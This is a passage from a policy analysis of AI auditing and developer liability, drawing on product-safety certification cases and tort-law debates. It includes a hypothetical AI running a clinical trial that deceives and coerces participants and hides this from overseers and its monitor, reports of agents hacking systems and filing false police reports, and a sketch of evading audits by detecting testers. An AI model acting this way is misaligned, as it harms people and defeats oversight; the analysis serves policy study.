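Making auditors liable raises *L*, but only as far as their assets and insurance allow. The FRONTIER Act instead gives immunity to IVOs, though not to compliance auditors. An IVO with three equal clients and only its licence to lose would stay honest only if *q*, the chance of exposure, exceeded a third. If re-audits kept *q* high, capping damages at a few times the annual fee might be a reasonable compromise between immunity and the risk of bankruptcy.

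### Weil's answer and its critics

Weil proposes that insurers choose and pay the examiners, so that a lenient examination would cost the insurer money. Suppose a developer offers a $20 million premium, and its faulty filter has a 5% chance of causing $500 million in insured claims. The insurer would expect to pay out $25 million, so it should refuse, charge more or require the developer to fix the filter.

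The same arithmetic fails for the worst disasters. If the policy pays at most $1 billion and the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, even if the pandemic costs everyone else trillions. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of these risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, defends licensed verifiers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, before Weil's essay, calls for the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard to be separate, with rules that protect the tester's financial independence. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, but says a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification. This concedes part of Weil's objection, which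 is that competition for developers' business pushes verifiers towards leniency. Fathom leaves open whether compulsory verification should have one verifier or several.

Fathom considers OpenAI's 2026 policy proposals the weakest on this question because they would let developers hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. Fathom reports that Anthropic supports licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers should "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator", which still seems to leave the choice to them. A developer that wanted strict audits could voluntarily let an outside body choose its evaluator.

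### What the 2026 measures leave out

Illinois adopted only the cheapest of the seven designs. The FRONTIER Act would add licences, which raise *L*, and require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, so the first one might check its own work. Connecticut's pilot, enacted in spring 2026, lets a state department approve up to five IVOs, but Weil expects developers to choose and pay them there too. California's AB 1 would go further by having the state assign evaluators.

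The White House accord has none of these protections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would probably bring her business, but she is right about the omission.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could fill some of these gaps by regulation. The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days and allows any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. That might be enough authority to require rotation or regular re-checks. Assignment would be harder to introduce by regulation, because the bill requires the developer itself to retain the IVO. Illinois legislators would probably have to amend their state's law, which they could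 do before the first audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

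## Product safety: private certifiers and delegated inspection

Some examiners stay strict even though the companies they examine pay them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods in the United States, has charged manufacturers since 1917, and about 22 billion products a year now carry its mark, according to Brundage and colleagues. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland also charged its clients, but it failed to notice for seven years that a French client was filling breast implants with unauthorised silicone. Something besides who pays must therefore affect how strict an examiner is. Aircraft and car makers do much of the checking themselves, so their industries help to show what it is.

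### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) exists because insurers feared losing money. In 1892 they considered not insuring the Chicago World's Fair, where builders had strung miles of untried electrical wiring through halls of plaster and jute. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, recounts that Merrill then opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol's stable, with backing from insurers and some manufacturers.

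Critics have long suspected that private standards are only as strict as the least careful manufacturer will accept. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared four pairs of public and private standards and found this suspicion mostly wrong for testing laboratories. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has its own engineers write its standards and applies them long before the industry formally approves them, so no single manufacturer has a veto. But UL still needs most manufacturers' support, and its engineers spoke of "what they can get away with".

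After testing a product, UL sends inspectors to the factory at least four times a year, usually unannounced, however good the manufacturer's record. Cheit knew of no comparable public enforcement scheme. In the early years, manufacturers owed UL's fee whether or not their products passed, and about half failed. UL also refused to advise manufacturers on failed products, so it never had to judge its own advice.

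UL rarely lost a customer by failing a product, so it risked little future income by being honest. Many cities wrote its standards into their building codes, large retailers put private safety standards into their purchase orders, and Cheit found almost no rival laboratories with different requirements. A manufacturer whose product failed therefore had no easier alternative.

The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites UL as proof that markets can regulate themselves. UL did begin without a government order, and officials have sometimes preferred its rules to their own. The CPSC, the US consumer product safety agency, learned of about 3,000 injuries from extension cords in 1975 and 1976, many of them burns to young children's mouths, but it rejected a trade association's request for a federal standard because it expected voluntary rules like UL's to reduce the accidents.

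But much of the demand for UL's mark comes from the law. Building codes in nearly every state require smoke alarms that meet UL's standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement. In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards expected more safety regulation and liability suits to increase demand for certification. The government also oversees UL. OSHA (1995), the federal workplace safety agency, relied on site visits to assess UL's staff and equipment when it reviewed UL's standing as a recognised laboratory. UL is therefore weak evidence that private checking can work without public rules.

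A certifier funded by fees also overlooks some risks. Cheit found that UL never seriously considered whether a product should be on the market at all, since it earns nothing from banned products. It was also reluctant to test for misuse. UL tested kerosene heaters with pure kerosene, although some people carried the fuel in old petrol cans, and traces of petrol could make a heater flare up. To test for this, UL would have had to decide how much petrol to add, and with enough petrol every heater fails. An AI certifier with the same habits might test how well a model helps honest biologists but neglect to test whether it could help an attacker.

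UL's checks have also missed fraud. Federal Pacific Electric sold many circuit breakers with UL's mark, but in 1980 the company's new owner told the CPSC that many of them did not fully meet UL's requirements. In a 1982 filing, the owner said Federal Pacific had obtained the mark through "deceptive and improper practices", according to LegalReader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). ASHI's *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005) reports that a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had cheated in the tests.

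The government did little better. Tests by the CPSC (1983) confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's requirements, but the agency closed its inquiry without deciding whether they were dangerous. Finding out would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's whole budget that year was $34 million.

### Private standards against public ones

Cheit's comparison gives some support to the claim that private bodies adapt faster than governments. The private bodies usually intervened early and kept revising their standards, while public agencies tended to act after a disaster, write one standard and not revise it. UL had more than 500 published standards in force, while the CPSC had adopted about a dozen since 1973, several of which the courts struck down.

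However, private bodies kept their standards up to date mainly where someone would pay. UL received requests for a special standard for aircraft fire extinguishers and thought there were good scientific reasons for one, but the market was too small to cover the cost. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes fire codes, neglected its own standard on those extinguishers so badly that by the late 1970s people considered it practically useless. After a series of grain elevator explosions in 1977, the association's committee on grain dust met but made no significant changes. The industry opposed any rules on clearing up the dust.

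Public standards were usually stricter than private ones. The American Gas Association's laboratory improved its rules for gas room heaters while the CPSC was considering its own, but it required a low-oxygen sensor only after the CPSC did. The laboratory kept certifying these heaters even though some of its staff wanted to ban them.

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so the market for certifying them is small, more like the market for certifying aircraft fire extinguishers than the one for toasters. But each developer could pay far more than an extinguisher maker, and those fees might be enough to keep a standard up to date.

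### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

European law sets broad safety requirements for medical devices, and the manufacturer decides how its product will meet them. Before selling a riskier device, the manufacturer must hire a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to examine devices or the systems for making them. The manufacturer pays the notified body and may choose one from any EU country. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, chose TÜV Rheinland.

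More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. The documents PIP gave TÜV named an approved medical silicone, but France's top court, the Cour de cassation (2023), recounts that PIP was using an unauthorised gel from October 2002.

TÜV Rheinland gave notice of its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP deceived the health authorities too. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. PIP went into liquidation that month.

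PIP's purchase records could have revealed that it was using unapproved gel. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence said TÜV should have noticed that the amount of approved gel PIP bought did not match the number of implants it made. Hardware records could expose an AI developer's hidden training runs in the same way.

Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should compensate the women. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued for €40,000, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

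German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). French courts have mostly ruled against TÜV. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. The court awarded €3,000 to each successful claimant, about €40 million in total, eleven years after the fraud came to light. A Paris court held TÜV responsible only from September 2006, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

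TÜV says that in May 2023 France's top court quashed all or part of the appeal rulings and sent the case to Lyon. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the same decisions as a final confirmation of TÜV's responsibility. The two accounts are compatible if the judges upheld the finding of negligence but wanted other questions reconsidered. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that in 2024 the court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for.

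So the same audits were judged negligent in France and adequate in Germany. This legal uncertainty makes it hard for certifiers to know how careful they need to be, and victims can't count on being compensated.

The scandal heavily influenced the EU's new device rules (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). The European Commission had recommended unannounced audits in 2013, noting that they were not an established practice. The 2017 regulation requires at least one every five years, and it made every notified body reapply for approval. Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the stronger powers to take several years to have an effect. It also complained that one notified body had refused to release information because its contract bound it to secrecy.

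Too few notified bodies gained approval in time. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. EU legislators responded by letting many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Patients will therefore have waited about a decade for the full benefit of the stricter checks.

### Boeing's own inspectors

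The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety rules for airliners and must certify each new design. It lacks the engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. The manufacturer pays their salaries. Brundage and colleagues report that by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts itself.

The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

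In Boeing's internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who spoke up. In 2021 Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the new software.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's software standard, DO-178C, as a model for AI. The standard requires companies to document software throughout its life, so that an outsider can trace what it does back to what its makers intended. Such records would help an AI auditor a great deal in checking compliance, but they wouldn't make the design itself any safer. The 737 MAX software did broadly what Boeing had designed it to do, and the design was dangerous.

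The FAA had the powers it needed but hesitated to use them. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if the design wasn't fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limits self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthens protection for whistleblowers. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against its inspectors, but that managers could still punish them through pay and furlough rankings. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, but their managers could still find similar ways to punish them.

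The FAA can also withdraw part of a delegation. In 2019 it took back the job of approving each finished 737 MAX, and it began returning some of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. Partial withdrawal could be useful for AI too, because an overseer that hesitated to revoke a lax verifier's whole licence could take over only its tests of biological safeguards.

### Cars: recalls or approval before sale

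American car makers do not need permission to sell a car that meets federal safety standards. Since the 1960s the government has written the standards, and the manufacturers have tested their own cars and certified that they comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars to test and can order recalls. Injured people can sue. The manufacturer pays for the original tests and, if it got them wrong, for the repairs and damages.

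In Europe a national authority must approve each type of car before sale. A technical service, often a private company such as TÜV, tests a sample car or watches the manufacturer test it, at the manufacturer's expense. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them, so a manufacturer can look for the most lenient authority.

It is hard to tell which system makes cars safer. Americans are more than twice as likely as people in the EU to die on the roads, but they also drive more, and roads, speeds and drinking habits differ.

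The weakness of the American system is that someone has to notice that separate accidents share a cause. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about the problem for about ten years, and the safety agency had twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

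Volkswagen's diesel fraud defeated pre-sale approval in both Europe and the United States. American law also requires a government certificate before sale for pollution, unlike for crash safety, but officials rely heavily on the manufacturer's own tests. Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

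Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars by driving them on roads with portable equipment, and published their results in 2014. American regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation and refused to certify its diesels for the next model year. The company admitted cheating in September 2015. The European Commission's scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but national authorities had not uncovered the cheating.

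Penalties also differed. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, including money for environmental projects, over about 475,000 cars, or roughly $31,000 per car. In Germany it paid a €1 billion fine and offered about 260,000 owners €830 million, or roughly €3,200 each. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.

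An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's trick by strengthening a filter whenever an account looked like an auditor's. Sampling everyday use, already proposed as a remedy for models that recognise testers, would also help to catch this.

### What private checking needs

Private checking seems to need a measurable standard, inspections that the company can't prepare for, buyers or insurers who lose money when the checking fails, and a public authority willing to withdraw approval.

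| Condition | UL | PIP implants | Boeing 737 MAX | Volkswagen diesels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Yes | Yes, for the gel | Weak for the new software | Yes, but only in the laboratory |
| Inspection the company can't prepare for | Yes | No | Inspectors on site, but under Boeing's managers | No |
| Buyers or insurers who bear the loss and can judge the risk | Yes, insurers | No, patients could not check the gel | No, airlines knew little about the software | No, the exhaust harmed other people |
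| Authority that withdraws approval | Yes, through building codes | After seven years | After the second crash | In the United States, after outsiders found the problem |

UL had all of these, but the circuit breakers show that these conditions don't guarantee success. Four industries are also too few to prove that each one is necessary.

Defenders of private checking can fairly reply that officials failed too. The FAA and the car safety agency had legal power and early warnings, and the CPSC could not afford to finish its inquiry. Replacing private inspectors with government ones would not by itself solve these problems. But surgeons, academics and public inspectors exposed the problems with the implants and the diesels, while private certifiers did not. That is a good reason to let several independent groups examine the same product.

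Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition, because there is still no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. Surprise inspection is feasible, and embedded evaluators come close to it, but the Illinois law does not guarantee the access inspectors would need.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. The worst harm from AI would fall mostly on people other than the developers' customers, much as the harm from Volkswagen's cars did. Fire insurers made UL strict because they paid when a building burned, but many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies.

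Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be a narrower power, and Illinois has nothing similar.

AI models also change too often to be certified once, as a toaster can be. Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and would regulate the company and its procedures instead of each model. That makes sense, but TÜV also examined PIP's procedures, and PIP still put a different gel in the implants. An AI certifier that follows Ball's advice would still need to run unannounced tests on the model that customers are actually using.

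## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Liability is supposed to make a developer pay for harm to outsiders that it could have prevented, much as the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories paid for fires.

### How expected damages buy care

A court awards damages after an accident, but the prospect of paying them can change what a company does beforehand. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, a survey by a Harvard law professor, describes a company that spends an amount *x* on precautions. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is

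*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

Under strict liability, the company pays *h* whenever the accident happens, so its expected cost equals the expected harm. It will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents on average. The court only has to measure the harm.

A negligence rule can also lead to the same spending. The court decides how much care was appropriate, and a company that took that much care pays nothing. This gives the company a good reason to reach the required level, but the court has to know what the right level was and what the company did.

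Courts judging negligence also tend to overlook the decision to do something risky. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of running someone over in his SUV. The court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests might escape liability even if it should not have released the model. Shavell adds that research is hard to fit into a negligence standard, so a court is unlikely to blame a company for failing to invent a better safeguard.

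Weil may be too pessimistic in expecting courts to require only well-established precautions. Kierans and colleagues recount a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason the same way about a cheap biological filter that no developer has yet installed.

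### Four ways to compare liability with regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability mostly leaves safety decisions to the party that knows more, because a developer understands its own model and safeguards better than officials do. But the chance of a biological attack also depends on how many people would attempt one, and intelligence agencies probably know more about that than any developer. Liability also relies on victims knowing what harmed them. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but establishing where a pandemic came from may take a government investigation.

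Liability is also usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because lawsuits happen only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage is smaller than it looks, partly because lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, so supervising them should be cheap compared with supervising every factory or restaurant.

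The chance of escaping a lawsuit and the inability to pay both weaken liability, and two invented examples show by how much.

### Harm that never reaches a court

Suppose a developer could spend $0.5 billion a year on monitoring that cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion cyberattack by 0.4 percentage points. The monitoring would prevent an average of $0.8 billion of harm a year (0.004 × $200 billion), which is more than it costs. A developer that always had to pay for the harm would therefore buy it.

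Now suppose that only half of such attacks lead to a judgment against the developer, perhaps because victims often can't prove which model the attackers used. The monitoring then saves the developer $0.4 billion a year, less than it costs, so the developer doesn't adopt it.

Courts could correct for this by awarding higher damages. If a harm of size *h* leads to a judgment with probability *q*, damages of *h*/*q* make the expected payment equal to the harm. With *q* at one half, damages double to $400 billion, and the developer's expected saving goes back up to $0.8 billion. For this to work, the court would need a reasonable estimate of how often developers escape liability, and the developer would have to be able to pay the $400 billion.

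### Harm larger than the company

A developer might also prevent a pandemic by holding back a model for several months. Suppose this costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $4 trillion pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. The delay would save society an average of $16 billion a year.

If a court could seize at most $1 trillion from the developer, the delay saves the developer only 0.004 × $1 trillion = $4 billion. The developer therefore releases the model, and society is $6 billion a year worse off than with the delay. This is a simple case of the judgment-proof problem. Larger damages can't solve it, because the court is already taking everything it can reach. The developer would gain from the delay only if a court could seize more than $2.5 trillion.

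| | Monitoring against a cyberattack | Delay to prevent a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Average saving to society | $0.8 billion | $16 billion |
| Saving to a developer that victims always sue successfully | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |
| Saving if only half of cases lead to a judgment | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Saving if half do and the court doubles damages | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |

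Even $1 trillion probably overstates what an AI company could pay after a disaster. Much of its market value consists of profits that investors expect in future, and those expectations would collapse. A court could seize the company's data centres and cash, but not the market value it had lost. Anthropic seems to accept that the harm could exceed a developer's ability to pay. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the company told investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

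When a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, negligence can work better than strict liability. Suppose the delay lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic from 1.2% to 0.8%. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $12 billion a year without the delay and $18 billion with it ($10 billion for the delay and $8 billion for the remaining risk). Under negligence, the delay would remove the developer's liability, so it would spend $10 billion on the delay to avoid $12 billion in expected damages. This works only if the developer expects a court to require the delay. Legislators could make that certain by writing the delay into law, but that would be a prescriptive rule.

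Shavell lists other remedies for the judgment-proof problem, including minimum asset requirements for anyone who wants to do something dangerous, criminal penalties, liability for a second party with some control over the first (in AI, perhaps a parent company), and safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) had already shown that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better, and that society generally gains from using both. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, and liability gives imperfect incentives because companies may escape suit or run out of money.

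### Charging for near misses

Nobody could collect full damages after the worst disasters, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting them earlier, when a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The developer would pay ordinary compensation for the harm and punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe it imposed on others.

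He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be split among the participants, so each would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

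Weil would combine this with strict liability by having courts treat frontier AI development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

The scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion in one case without going bankrupt, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards could together cover a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover no more than $100 billion. Weil, who uses the same two ratios, concedes that at ten to one, punitive damages probably wouldn't make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

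Events in 2026 suggest that near misses involving runaway agents may be fairly common. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups list in their complaint agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups allege that the companies were investigating thousands of such events. But only someone who has suffered harm can sue for damages. Hugging Face presumably could, but the other incidents seem to have hurt few people badly enough to support a large claim.

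Biological attacks fit the scheme less well. If a model helps an amateur who then fails to grow the pathogen, or whom the police arrest in time, nobody is injured, so nobody can sue. These near misses would be very informative, but no jury would hear about them. Weil also mentions that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could train its agents to avoid causing small harms to other companies without making its model any less useful to a terrorist.

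American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil can point to a 1993 decision that upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

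The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Regulators do face the same problem, but they can often choose a sensible safeguard from a rough estimate, whereas a tenfold error by a jury changes the award tenfold.

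### Tort law as a gap-filler

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who give tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, a smaller role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They value it because it applies to AI developers without any new statute, and because lobbyists would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than one agency. They argue that lawsuits can fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI properly, and can then back up the rules, since courts treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

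Weil expects that developers facing full liability would adopt any sensible rule without being told to. He also argues that rules can't require safeguards that nobody has invented, while strict liability rewards a company for looking for them. This advantage is limited, because a developer that discovers a better safeguard bears the whole cost of the research and its rivals can copy the result. Weil therefore also supports prizes and subsidies for safety research.

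The two sides also disagree about innovation. A useful model benefits many people who never pay the developer, so making the developer pay for all the harm could stop it from releasing a model that does more good than harm. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly and leave the liability in place. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts also make mistakes, and that unpredictable judgments discourage useful activity. They think safety standards set in advance can help if companies that comply face smaller penalties or, in some situations, none. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think such protection is risky for AI while nobody knows which safeguards are good enough.

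Negligence liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests whether its model helps with pathogens creates a record that a victim's lawyers could use against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring the tests by law, counting them in the developer's favour, or using strict liability for some risks. The annual audits in Illinois could also help, because they produce evidence that a developer worried about lawsuits might prefer not to have. Weil and Arnold likewise think outside evaluations can make liability work better, but doubt that evaluations achieve much if nobody has to pay for the harm.

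### American lawsuits so far

Most of the injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She argued for strict liability, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In 2025 the judge allowed strict liability and negligence claims to proceed, the National Law Review reports. The judge also said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, the think tank AEI notes. If courts did treat it as speech, constitutional protection could defeat most claims of this kind. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the judge's reasoning in that case.

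OpenAI faces many similar claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the company denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". By July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of self-harm suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to grow from about two dozen to at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). California has combined many of the suits into one proceeding.

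Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, so at least one suit comes close to the dangers that frontier AI laws address. In California, women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes that its Grok model made of them. A federal judge refused to pause that case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

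In a dispute where nobody was injured, Anthropic agreed to pay a much larger sum, $1.5 billion, for using copyrighted books to train its models, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that worked on the case. Copyright law allows a fixed range of damages for each work, so authors don't have to prove what they lost. Legislators could also set fixed damages for some AI harms, which would spare victims some of the work of proving their losses.

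The most ambitious suit seeks a court order instead of damages. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law. Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem because it would apply before a catastrophe. It would also put a single state judge in charge of regulating most of the American frontier AI industry, without an agency's staff or technical expertise.

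### Speed

These cases support the critics' claim that tort law develops slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that most claims settle before judgment and that the rest can take years. Garcia's suit settled after about 15 months and left the main legal questions open. One is whether a chatbot is a product, which can be subject to strict product liability, or a service. The judge in Garcia's case treated the chatbot as a product, but OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The National Law Review predicts that appeal courts will take up such questions before the end of the decade.

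Weil agrees that judges may move too slowly, and wants legislatures to establish strict liability and punitive damages in advance. Developers would then respond because they expect to pay, long before anyone wins a case. There is some evidence for this, since Character.AI barred minors from its chatbots before it settled, though it was also under public pressure. But liability that needs a new statute has to get through the same legislatures as regulation. Its advantage comes once the statute passes, because a duty to pay for harm doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

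### Proof of causation

A victim has to show that the developer's conduct caused the injury. Someone who loses money to a thief may never learn that an AI system helped steal the password. In the suicide cases, lawyers must separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life. The families of people killed in a biological attack would have to show that the model made a difference, and the developer would reply that the attacker could have used a textbook or a rival's model.

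Records of the attacker's conversations could settle this if he used the developer's own service and the developer kept them. If he ran stolen or openly published weights on his own computer, there might be no records. Weil argues that AI harms will be easier to trace than damage from climate change, where nobody can link a particular storm to a particular power station. That is surely true, but the developer would still escape liability in many cases, as in the cyberattack example.

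### Misuse by third parties

Courts often excuse a company when a criminal misuses its product in a way the company could not have foreseen. AI developers will find this defence difficult to use in cases involving biological weapons, since they have publicly warned about them for years. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and Congress gave the gun industry broad protection in 2005. Nuclear operators, by contrast, remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI.

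A woman has sued OpenAI in an American court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Weil's strict liability might not cover misuse either. Courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. A developer arguably keeps control of a model that customers use over the internet, but it loses control of a model whose weights anyone can download.

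### Competitive pressure

Liability should restrain a race better than a voluntary pledge does, because a company that cuts corners has to pay for the harm it causes even if it promised nothing. But liability restrains companies with fewer assets less. The $0.5 billion monitoring system would save a start-up with only $20 billion in assets 0.004 × $20 billion = $80 million a year, so the start-up would not buy it even if every victim sued successfully. A careful $1 trillion company could then lose customers to a smaller rival that did not buy the system.

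van der Merwe and colleagues identify another problem, which resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize. If several developers judge the danger of similar models, the one that most underestimates it will release most eagerly. The threat of damages doesn't restrain a company that wrongly believes its model is safe. Weil would answer this with compulsory insurance, which adds a second, more cautious judge of the risk.

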